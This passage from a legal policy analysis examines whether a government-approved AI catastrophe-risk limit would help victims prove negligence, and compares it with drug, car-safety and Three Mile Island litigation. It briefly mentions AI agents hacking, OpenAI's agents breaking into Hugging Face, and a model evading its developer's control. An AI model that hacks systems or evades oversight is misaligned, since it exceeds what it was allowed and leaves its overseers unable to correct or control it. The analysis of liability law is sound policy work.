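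The reply therefore supports a modified version of the original claim. A law could create provable violations if it specified the tests, the estimation method, the percentile and the documents that a developer must file. The risk number would then have the indirect role that Koessler and colleagues propose, and officials could cite it as a reason to tighten a proxy when new evidence showed that the proxy allowed too much risk. But a developer could meet every requirement while its true risk was above 1 in 10,000, and an enforcer could not reliably prove that it was.

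## Exceeding the number as proof of negligence

A filed estimate above the limit could also matter in a private lawsuit. After a disaster, the victims or their families would probably sue the developer for negligence. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, explains that such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions (known as a breach), a legally recognised injury, and proof that the failure caused the injury. Supporters who say that a risk number would give courts a settled measure of negligence are talking about breach, and the victims would still have to prove the other three elements.

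Without a number, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. It often looks at what other companies do, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a court found a tugboat at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly sailed without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. The paper argues that voluntary standards for AI already have potential legal force, because courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A respected risk number might therefore influence a court before any government approved it.

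Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later turned the comparison into a formula. Under it, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm.

For rare catastrophes, the answer depends heavily on *L*. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the court values each life at $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill 50 people, the safeguard is worth only $100,000 a year, and the developer could argue that reasonable care did not require spending more than that. If it would kill a million people, the safeguard is worth $2 billion a year. Expert witnesses could argue indefinitely about the death toll. With an approved limit of 1 in 10,000, the victims would not need to win that argument, because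 the legislature would already have decided that 3 in 10,000 was too much.

### When breaking a safety law counts as negligence

Supporters rely on the doctrine of negligence per se. Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, states roughly that a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident the person caused and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian at 50 miles per hour where the limit is 30 can't argue that 50 was a reasonable speed on that road.

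The condition about the type of accident can defeat a claim even when the violation is obvious. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that an animal-health law required, and a storm washed them overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but Parliament had required pens to stop the spread of disease, so the owner of the sheep could not use the violation to recover the loss.

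A defendant can also defeat the claim with an excuse, such as having used reasonable care in trying to comply, which section 15 of the *Restatement* recognizes. Similarly, under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a violation that meets the conditions creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. A developer would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption if it used the required method, obtained an estimate of 0.8 in 10,000 and learned only after the disaster that the true figure was about 3 in 10,000. It would not have a good chance if it filed an estimate of 3 in 10,000 and released the model anyway.

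States also differ in how much weight they give a violation. In many states, an unexcused violation settles the question of breach. California's presumption is weaker, and some states treat a violation only as evidence for the jury to consider. In New York, violating a specific duty in a state statute is negligence per se, but violating a regulation or local ordinance is only some evidence of negligence. The form of approval could therefore determine how much a number helps victims. A New York court might treat a limit as conclusive if it appears in a statute, but only as some evidence if it appears in an agency's rule. If the government had merely announced the number as a goal, a developer that exceeded it would not have violated any law by doing so.

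### Whether a limit on total risk fits the doctrine

A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 sets a result for the developer to achieve, whereas a speed limit is a clear rule of conduct that a driver can follow by checking the speedometer. In *Eisenhuth v. Moneyhon* (1954), Ohio's Supreme Court applied negligence per se to laws that impose a specific duty, but not to laws that define a duty in general terms and leave the jury to evaluate the facts. A ban on "unreasonable risk" would clearly fall into the general category. The approved number looks more specific, but if the jury had to work out the true risk before it could find a violation, a defendant could argue that the law still imposed only a general duty.

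Legislators could avoid this problem by applying the limit to the filed estimate and prohibiting a developer from releasing or operating a model while that estimate is above 1 in 10,000. A jury would then only need to know what the estimate was and whether the model was in use.

A limit on the whole industry's risk would be much harder to use as proof of negligence. If five developers each imposed a risk of 0.3 in 10,000, together they would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000, but none would have broken a rule addressed to it. The legislature would have to give each developer a share of the permitted risk before a victim could accuse any of them of a violation.

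Defendants might also argue that a limit on total societal risk protects the public in general rather than a particular class of victims. Under Section 288 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which gives this argument some support, courts should not borrow a standard from a law whose only purpose is to protect the state's own interests, or rights that people hold only as members of the public. But a protected class can be very large, which weakens the argument. Speed limits, for example, protect everyone on or near the road. Similarly, a limit on catastrophic deaths is meant to protect the people a catastrophe would kill, even though nobody could name them in advance.

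The definition of the harm is a bigger obstacle. The hypothetical limit covers a single event that kills more than 50 people. If a biological attack killed 30, a court could treat their families like the owner of the sheep, because the law the developer broke was meant to prevent a different kind of event. Injured survivors and bankrupt businesses might have the same trouble even after an attack that killed 500, because the limit counts only deaths. For the number to help these plaintiffs, the legislature would have to say that the law also aims to prevent smaller events and other losses from the same dangers.

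### SB 53 and enforcement by the attorney general

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so it is a useful test of whether a transparency law can support negligence per se. If a company's framework promised a safeguard for every model above some capability threshold, and the company released such a model without the safeguard, it would have violated the law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk would also help a court identify the type of harm the law is meant to prevent. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists the incidents this definition covers, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

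But many other violations of SB 53 would be nearly useless to a victim suing the developer. If a developer left a section out of a transparency report and a terrorist then used its model in an attack, the victims' families would have to show that including the section would have changed what someone did. Perhaps a state official would have intervened or a customer would have stopped using the model, but this would be hard to prove.

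A developer could also argue that California deliberately chose disclosure over liability. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take steps against misuse, but that the governor vetoed in 2024. Latham & Watkins says SB 53 does not impose "downstream liability". On this view, a court that treated a breach of the framework as negligence would be imposing a policy that had failed to become law.

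Only the Attorney General can recover civil penalties, but a bereaved family would be seeking damages for negligence, and California law would in principle let it cite the violation as evidence. However, a California appeals court held in *Quiroz v. Seventh Avenue Center* (2006) that section 669 is a rule about evidence and doesn't create a separate right to sue. The family would still need an ordinary negligence claim, and the developer could dispute that it owed any duty to strangers whom someone else had attacked.

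Section 22757.12, which contains the main duties, has no clause that bars private suits. The only private claims that Latham & Watkins describes are those of whistleblowers. California's Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. If a law with a risk number had a similar clause, the number might be of little use to victims even when the developer had clearly exceeded it.

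A more common kind of clause preserves existing claims. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that a draft federal framework from June would keep common law remedies, including product liability claims. That would let victims sue, but it wouldn't require a court to treat a violation of the federal rules as proof of negligence. The simplest solution would be for the legislature to state the intended effect in the statute, for example by providing that exceeding the number establishes breach in a suit by anyone injured in the resulting event.

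### Proving that the excess risk caused the disaster

Suppose a law of this kind exists, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer files an estimate of 3 in 10,000 and releases its model anyway. A criminal group then uses the model to prepare an attack that kills 200 people. The filed estimate makes breach easy to prove, but causation is harder to prove because the law allowed the developer to impose some risk, and the attack might have happened even if the developer had stayed within the limit.

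Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A patient usually can't prove that a drug caused a birth defect if the defect also occurs without the drug. Some courts therefore ask whether the drug more than doubled the risk. If it did, more than half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to the drug, and a jury can conclude that the drug more likely than not caused the patient's injury. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in the second *Daubert* decision. Other courts accept a smaller increase when they have good evidence about the individual patient.

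For the AI case, the permitted risk would take the place of the background risk. If the developer's risk is *r* and the limit is *m*, the share of the risk that is excessive is

(*r* − *m*) / *r*.

If the risk is 3 in 10,000, the excess is 2 in 10,000, or two thirds of the risk. The families could argue that the attack more likely than not came from the part of the risk that the developer had no right to impose. If the risk is 1.5 in 10,000, the excess is one third of the risk, so the claim would fail even though the developer had broken the law. The claim succeeds only when the developer's risk is more than twice the limit.

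A court would not have to reason this way, and there are good reasons to think it shouldn't rely on the total alone. The calculation assumes that a law-abiding developer would have run exactly the maximum risk allowed. But if no available safeguard could have brought the model's risk below the limit, the developer could have obeyed the law only by keeping the model off the market. Had it done so, the model would have contributed nothing to the attack, so the families could argue that the whole 3 in 10,000 was excess.

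The total also doesn't show which danger the developer failed to control. Suppose the 3 in 10,000 consists of 2.5 from cyberattacks and 0.5 from biological attacks, and the developer could have complied by adding a cyber safeguard that cut the cyberattack risk to 0.5. If the 200 people died in a biological attack, that safeguard would have made no difference, even though two thirds of the total risk was unlawful. If they died in a cyberattack, the unlawful share of the cyberattack risk is 2 out of 2.5, or 80 percent.

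The same reasoning can support a claim when the developer's total risk is 1.5 in 10,000, only 50 percent above the limit. Suppose cyberattacks accounted for 0.6 of the 1.5, and a missing safeguard would have reduced that 0.6 to 0.1. Then 83 percent of the cyber risk was excess, and victims of a cyberattack could pass the doubling test. A filing that broke the risk down by danger and recorded each safeguard's effect would therefore help a court much more than a single number.

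All of this assumes that the attackers used the developer's model and that it made a difference. Panellists quoted by Keith warned that responsibility is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an AI agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open-source model. California's AB 316, which Latham & Watkins also describe, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't help a family prove that the system caused the harm.

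A strict doubling test would also give developers a strange incentive. A company could run up to twice the permitted risk without owing compensation under this theory, then become liable for the entire loss once its risk rose slightly further. A legislature could avoid this jump by awarding damages in proportion to the share of the risk above the permitted level. If the attack caused $900 million in losses, a developer at 1.5 in 10,000 would pay $300 million and a developer at 3 in 10,000 would pay $600 million. Many American states already accept proportional damages in some cases where a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of survival. The damages would still be as uncertain as the risk estimate, but small errors in the estimate would have smaller effects on what the developer owed.

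### How jurors might react to a filed estimate

A document showing that a company calculated a danger and went ahead anyway can anger a jury, even if the calculation was sensible. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this reaction on almost 500 jury-eligible adults in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000).

Participants read about a car company whose faulty electrical design led to four burn deaths a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $400 for each of 40,000 cars. They had to decide whether the company should pay punitive damages and how much. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and are added to any compensation for the victims.

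Viscusi varied how the company made its decision. In one version, it did no formal analysis. In others, it compared the cost of the safer design with the value of the lives saved. In one of these, the company valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded the victims' families, and estimated the benefits at $3.2 million. In another, it used $3 million per life, a figure from the federal agency that regulates car safety, and estimated the benefits at $12 million. In both, the safer design cost more than the company's estimate of its benefits.

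The mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if they had analysed the risk. Awards also rose when the company had placed a higher value on life, even though such a company would be willing to spend more on safety. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors used the higher figure as an anchor, a starting point that pulled their awards upwards.

This suggests that if a developer is above its approved limit, the file could support punitive damages as well as prove breach. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A filed estimate of 3 in 10,000, three times the legal maximum, would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger, and a lawyer could show the jury that it accepted the risk.

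It is less clear whether state approval would soften the reaction to a developer below the limit. The closest test is the version with the federal value of life, where the official figure did not protect the company. But the agency in that story had only supplied that figure and had not approved the four deaths a year. Jurors might feel differently if a legislature had openly accepted the remaining risk, or they might be angry with both the company and the legislature. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a regulator had approved the risk and others that the company had chosen the limit itself.

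The results may not carry over to AI. The jurors in the study answered questions about a short hypothetical story, without weeks of evidence or a real defendant. They were setting punishment, not deciding whether the company had been negligent. They also knew that the defect had killed people, whereas an AI developer would have written its estimate before anyone died.

If developers expect juries to punish them for analyzing risks, they have a reason not to write their estimates down. A law that required every developer to file an estimate would take away the option of not writing one. It might also make the documents look less cold-blooded, since a company could truthfully say that it had calculated the probability of mass death because the law required it to.

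### Bills that let victims sue without a number

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI companies without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. They respond to a legal gap that became more visible after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. In Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law".

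Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it. Companies and people would also be liable if they knowingly operated an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to block violations.

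The bill leaves courts to decide what safeguards are "reasonable", so the victim and the developer could dispute breach just as they would in an ordinary negligence case. An approved number could help settle that dispute, but so could a simpler rule about monitoring or isolating agents during tests. The knowledge requirement is easier to satisfy. A developer that had published test results showing that its model could hack corporate networks would struggle to deny that it knew.

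The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on October 7 (Targeted News Service), goes further. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. This is a form of strict liability, so victims would not have to prove breach. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters for catastrophes because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes the aim as making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages.

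Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove. To win a negligence claim against the developer at 1.5 in 10,000, the families must connect the deaths to the excess third of the risk. Under strict liability, they would only have to connect the deaths to the developer's system, because the developer would also have to pay for harm from the permitted part of the risk. A victim would generally be better off with this rule than with a risk number, if the law covered the harm. Crowell & Moring describe both the Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act as creating claims over hacking by AI agents, so neither might cover a death from a pathogen that a chatbot had helped a terrorist to grow.

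Other proposals would treat AI systems more like ordinary products. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. According to Senate Judiciary Committee material, the bill does not prescribe particular steps for companies to take. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a plaintiff alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. The plaintiff could also ask the court to infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, if harm of that kind ordinarily results from a defect. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would not require proof of an alternative design when the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's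 *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

Some plaintiffs are already going to court without waiting for Congress to act. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, and that Florida's Attorney General has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. As the firm describes them, neither case depends on a stated probability of harm.

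The Trump administration prefers liability to new regulation in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reported. But people can usually claim damages only after they have been harmed, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer before it had compensated the victims. A risk number could let a regulator intervene earlier. A legislature could combine the two approaches by making developers strictly liable for the harm they cause and prohibiting them from operating a model whose filed estimate is above the limit. Victims would then not have to prove negligence, so they would not need the number for that purpose.

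## Compliance with the number as a defence in court

If the law allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a court finds a developer negligent for running a risk of 3 in 10,000, a developer running a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 will argue that it was not negligent. It will say that the legislature decided how much risk was acceptable and that a jury has no right to demand less. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what kind of law contains the number.

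Suppose a safeguard that costs $1 million a year would have cut the developer's risk from 0.9 to 0.3 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would kill about 10,000 people and the court values each life at $10 million, the safeguard would have prevented $6 million a year in expected losses. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer was negligent not to buy it, even though its risk was below the limit.

### Why compliance is usually only evidence of care

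Section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the usual American rule. Compliance with a statute is evidence that the defendant was careful, but a jury can still find negligence if a reasonable company would have taken further precautions. For example, a driver who obeys a 30-mile-per-hour limit in thick fog may still be careless. *Ordinary care; evidence*, a standard New Mexico jury instruction for cases against suppliers, likewise treats compliance with government rules as evidence but "not conclusive".

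Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, explains that lawyers usually trace the rule to an 1892 case about a railroad crossing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the legislature nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what care every crossing would need.

Critics consider the rule lopsided because breaking a safety standard can prove negligence, while meeting it can't disprove negligence. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, argued for a stronger defence. Regulators have specialist knowledge and can look at a whole industry, whereas a jury sees one accident. The threat of damages on top of regulation may also discourage useful activities. Opponents reply that regulators miss things. Even the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, has acknowledged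 "serious scientific deficiencies".

Geistfeld thinks the rule is more consistent than it looks, because most safety regulations deal with only part of a danger. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million a year and would prevent $2 million of expected harm from cyberattacks and another $2 million from biological attacks. A regulator responsible only for cyberattacks would sensibly decline to require it. A court that had to consider both kinds of attack could find that the developer should have taken the precaution, without disagreeing with the regulator.

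On this account, compliance should be a complete defence if the regulators considered all the dangers in the case and rejected the precaution the plaintiff says was missing. But the defence weakens if a better precaution has since appeared, if an old one has become cheaper, or if people have discovered new risks. The defendant has to prove that the regulators meant to settle the question, because courts presume that a safety standard is only a minimum.

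A risk number would usually fail this test, since it covers only one kind of harm. Legislators could also choose 1 in 10,000 without considering whether the $1 million safeguard was worth buying. Even if an agency did consider it, AI safeguards change so quickly that its conclusion might be out of date within a year. The families in the example should therefore be able to take their case to a jury under the usual rule. The developer could tell the jurors that its risk was below the official limit, which might persuade some of them.

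### Stronger defences and savings clauses

A legislature can give compliance more weight. In Colorado and Utah, a product that meets government standards is presumed not to be defective, so the plaintiff loses without evidence to rebut this. A similar rule for AI might require the families to show that the risk limit had left open whether the developer needed the safeguard. But the presumption may not cover every claim. In *Slisze v. Stanley-Bostitch*, Utah's Supreme Court held that the state's presumption did not stop a plaintiff from suing for negligence as well as for a defective product.

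A complete defence ends the case once the defendant proves compliance. Michigan passed a law of this kind for drugs in 1995 and repealed it in 2023. Under that law, if the FDA had approved a drug and its label, patients generally could not sue the manufacturer unless the manufacturer had deceived or bribed the agency. Under a similar rule for AI, the families could not use the $1 million safeguard to prove negligence, however little it cost compared with the harm it would have prevented.

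Preemption has much the same effect. The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace state law, including negligence law. Congress can write this into the statute (express preemption), or a court can infer it if the state rule conflicts with the federal one or Congress has taken over the whole field. Geistfeld observes that defendants prefer preemption to an ordinary compliance defence because a judge can decide how much weight to give compliance but must obey a federal statute. A risk number in a California statute could not preempt California's own negligence law, although the legislature could change that law directly.

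The strongest proposals for AI would give a developer immunity from some lawsuits in exchange for certification by an approved body.

By contrast, a savings clause states that compliance leaves other legal claims intact. For example, the draft federal framework from June would have kept common law remedies. If Congress adopted a risk number with such a clause, a developer could still present its compliance as evidence but would find it harder to argue that compliance ended the case.

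Compliance with the number could still defeat a claim, even if the statute preserved common-law liability. The federal car-safety statute provided that compliance with a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but Alexis Geier lost her claim that Honda should have put an airbag in her 1987 car. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the claim conflicted with a federal decision to let manufacturers introduce a mixture of restraint systems gradually. The statute's provision on common-law liability did not prevent that kind of implied preemption. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim about seatbelts, because giving manufacturers a choice between two types of belt was not an important goal of the federal rule.

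An AI developer could argue, as in Geier, that Congress chose a limit of 1 in 10,000 to balance safety against innovation, and that a jury would upset that balance by requiring 0.3 in 10,000. The argument would be stronger if the official explanation of the limit discussed the benefits of AI at length. A carefully drafted savings clause would therefore state that the number is a minimum standard and that requiring greater safety does not conflict with it.

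### Two kinds of FDA approval

The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, arguing among other things that the catheter's design was defective. The FDA had given the device premarket approval, which required the agency to weigh the device's likely benefits against its risks. These reviews took an average of 1,200 hours per application. After approval, the manufacturer could not make changes that affected safety without the FDA's permission.

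The federal medical device statute bars states from adding requirements that differ from the federal ones. The Court held by eight votes to one that a duty under state negligence law was such a requirement, so the Riegels' main claims failed. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that has violated the federal requirements. Twelve years earlier, the Court had allowed claims about a pacemaker that reached the market through a much quicker review, in which the FDA asked only whether the device was substantially equivalent to an older one.

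Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan entered an artery during an injection. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth should have given a stronger warning about that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. The federal drug statute had no clause expressly overriding state law on prescription drugs, and an FDA rule allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval, so the company could have obeyed both federal and state law. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, makers of generic drugs won a similar dispute because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own.

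The comparison suggests that federal approval of a risk number would not by itself block damages claims. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 lets a developer reduce its risk further, just as the FDA's rule let Wyeth strengthen its warning, so a developer could comply with both the ceiling and a stricter duty under state law. If Congress instead required an agency to approve each model with a fixed set of safeguards, and prohibited states from adding requirements, the families' position would be much closer to the Riegels'.

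### Three Mile Island

The litigation over Three Mile Island is the closest precedent for how a risk number might affect a court case. Unlike either FDA case, it involved a numerical limit on danger. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down and released radioactive material. Thousands of residents and businesses sued.

Some of them settled early. In 1985 a county judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 injury cases, including almost $1.1 million for a five-year-old boy, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. But about 2,000 people with injury claims were still in court a decade later.

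In 1988 Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over suits about nuclear accidents, including suits already filed. The courts were to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, unless it was inconsistent with federal nuclear law. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, decided in 1991 that the state's standard of care was inconsistent and that federal law had displaced it.

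The judges then had to decide which of two rules in the nuclear regulations was the federal standard. The first set maximum limits. An operator could not expose a member of the public to more than 0.5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological effect), and it had to keep the concentration of each radioactive substance in air and water at the edge of the site below a listed value. The second required operators to make every reasonable effort to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA, given the available technology and the cost of improvements. The regulator had published design targets for meeting this second rule, at a few thousandths of a rem a year.

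Sylvia Rambo, the trial judge, combined the two in 1994. If releases stayed below the design targets, the operator would not be liable. If they exceeded the maximum limits, it would have breached its duty. In between, plaintiffs could win by showing that the operator had not used its best efforts to reduce the releases. Neither side accepted this scheme.

On appeal in *In Re TMI*, Judge Scirica (1995) held that the maximum limits alone were the standard of care. The regulations stated that the design targets were not to be treated as radiation protection standards. Scirica also objected that, because ALARA depends on whether a further reduction is worth its cost, jurors applying it would be deciding an ordinary negligence case and setting the permissible level of radiation plant by plant. A fully diligent operator could still be liable under a standard it could not have known beforehand.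 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could still cite operators for ignoring ALARA, but victims could not rely on it.

The defendants lost on the other main question. They conceded that radioactivity at the edge of the site had exceeded the concentration limits, but argued that the excess had reached only the island, part of the river and some uninhabited islands nearby. They said each plaintiff had to prove that the radiation was above the limit where he or she had been. Scirica disagreed, because the regulations prohibited excessive releases whether or not anyone was in the affected area. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the limits applied only to normal operation and not to accidents. The defendants' concession therefore established breach for every plaintiff.

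The same reasoning would apply to a limit on an AI developer's total risk. Victims would only have to show that the developer's total risk was too high, not that it had endangered each of them by more than some amount.

The plaintiffs still had to prove that radiation from the accident had reached them and caused their illnesses, although they did not have to show that their own doses were above the limits. This was difficult because most of the illnesses were cancers, which are common without any accident. The American Nuclear Society, an organisation of nuclear professionals, reports an estimated average dose of 0.008 rem for people within 10 miles and no more than 0.1 rem for anyone. The plaintiffs wanted to show that the doses had been much higher.

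Rambo held hearings on the plaintiffs' experts in 1995 and 1996. She thought most of the experts were well qualified, but excluded most of their testimony on dose because she found their methods or data unreliable. Without that testimony, the ten plaintiffs due to go to trial first as test cases could not connect their cancers to the accident, so Rambo ruled against them. She then dismissed the claims of the almost 2,000 other plaintiffs for the same reason.

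In 1999 McKee, writing for the Third Circuit, upheld the ruling against the ten but revived the other claims. CBS News reported that the court relied on the remaining plaintiffs' constitutional right to a jury. Rambo ruled against them again, and the appeals court left her decision in place when they appealed (Nygaard, 2002, *TMI Cases Consolidated v. General Public Utilities Corp*). A lawyer who had worked on the case from the beginning said that nothing more could be done for the 1,990 plaintiffs (Associated Press, *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*).

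So the people who settled in 1985, before the courts had defined the operators' duty, received money, while those who later won the ruling on breach recovered nothing from the litigation. A companion decision in 1995 allowed the later plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995), but their claims never got far enough for a jury to award any.

### The pipefitter at Commonwealth Edison

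The Three Mile Island defendants had exceeded the limits, so the case does not directly show what happens to a plaintiff when an operator has complied. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, had dealt with that situation a year earlier in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison Company* (Ripple, 1994).

James O'Conner worked as a pipefitter at one of Commonwealth Edison's nuclear plants in 1983. One night he felt warm while working and believed he had received too much radiation. His three dosimeters recorded 0.045 rem. The legal limit for workers was 12 rem a year, according to the court's opinion. About ten months later, a doctor diagnosed cataracts and attributed them to radiation.

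O'Conner argued that under Illinois law the federal limits were only evidence of reasonable care. Illinois courts had treated safety rules this way in cases about hospitals and railroad cars. Ripple thought nuclear safety was different because the regulations were strict and left no room for local variation. He added that even if Illinois wanted a stricter standard, federal law would override it. He held that the federal regulations were the "sole measure" of the company's duty. Cordes (1994), the NRC's solicitor, singled out this holding as significant in *Litigation Report*, a memo to the agency's commissioners.

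O'Conner would probably have lost under any standard. The experts agreed that radiation causes cataracts only above about 200 rem, more than 4,000 times his recorded dose. The court excluded his doctor's claim to be able to recognise radiation cataracts by looking at them, and without it O'Conner could not prove causation. The case is good evidence of how judges treat a numerical limit, but it doesn't show that a worker with an otherwise strong claim lost because of the limit.

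The ruling is also in tension with *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a $10 million punitive award under state law for plutonium contamination. Ripple reconciled the two by distinguishing safety standards, which only the federal government could set, from remedies, which the states could still provide. But a large award under state law also pressures a company to be safer than the federal rules require, so standards and remedies are harder to separate than this distinction suggests.

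### Who gained from the radiation limits

Supporters of a risk number can point out that the limits spared the Three Mile Island plaintiffs a long dispute over reasonable care. Lawyers could rely on a radiation reading at the edge of the site instead of arguing about training, equipment and the decisions operators made during the accident.

This advantage may have been small. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had strongly criticised the operators' training and the industry's failure to learn from earlier problems, so the plaintiffs might well have proved negligence without the limits. They lost on causation, which the limits did not help them prove.

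The appeal ruling would hurt victims of a different kind of accident, one in which releases stayed below the limits but the operator could cheaply have reduced them. Under Rambo's scheme, those victims could have won by showing that the operator had not made enough effort. After the appeal they had no claim, even though ALARA still required that effort. Only the NRC could enforce the duty, and the law at the time limited its power to do so. After the accident, regulators wanted to fine the Three Mile Island defendants $725,000, but a statutory maximum reduced the fine to $155,000.

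The limits were also old. Regulators had adopted the 0.5 rem figure in 1960 and said they would have set a lower one if it were practical. In 1991 the NRC cut it to 0.1 rem. Scirica applied the rules in force in 1979, as courts normally do, so an operator that had exposed people to 0.4 rem that year would have met the standard of care, even though the dose was four times the limit in force by the time of the ruling. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if officials were slow to revise a limit or the method for estimating whether a developer was within it.

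The nuclear rulings support the critics more than the supporters. The plaintiffs gained a point they might have won anyway, while later victims lost the right to complain about avoidable danger. But this happened because the federal limits displaced state law. If the limits had been only a minimum, a violation could still have proved breach, and victims of a compliant operator could still have argued that it should have done more.

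### How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI

The courts in these cases relied on decades of exclusive federal control over nuclear safety, which began when Congress made nuclear energy a government monopoly in 1946. AI has no comparable history. A court would have much less reason to treat a risk number as the whole standard of care, unless Congress clearly chose to displace state law.

The other large difference is that inspectors can measure radiation, whereas a yearly probability of catastrophe is estimated with a risk model. A radiation reading also doesn't change when someone falls ill, but a disaster is strong evidence that the developer's risk was above the limit.

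A limit on the developer's true risk would therefore give it a weak defence. After the event that the limit was supposed to make unlikely, the developer would normally have to prove to a court that its risk had been below 1 in 10,000. The uncertainty that makes it hard for a regulator to prove that the limit was exceeded would then count against the developer.

The position is reversed if the law applies the limit to a filed estimate, which is also the easiest way to make violations possible to prove. A developer that filed 0.8 in 10,000 by the approved method could prove with one document that it had complied, even if the disaster showed that the estimate was badly wrong. If compliance were a complete defence, the families would lose unless they could show that the developer had used the method improperly or concealed evidence. The developer would also have produced the estimate that protected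 it. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the defendants admitted exceeding the limits, and an inspector with suitable instruments could have checked a similar reading.

Causation might be easier to prove for AI than it was for radiation. A cancer doesn't come with a record of what caused it, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers may have logs of an attacker's conversations with it. The families would still have to show that the model's help made a difference. If the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately, there might be no logs. The defeat of the Three Mile Island plaintiffs therefore shows that proving a breach may not help plaintiffs much, but it doesn't mean that AI victims would lose for the same reason.

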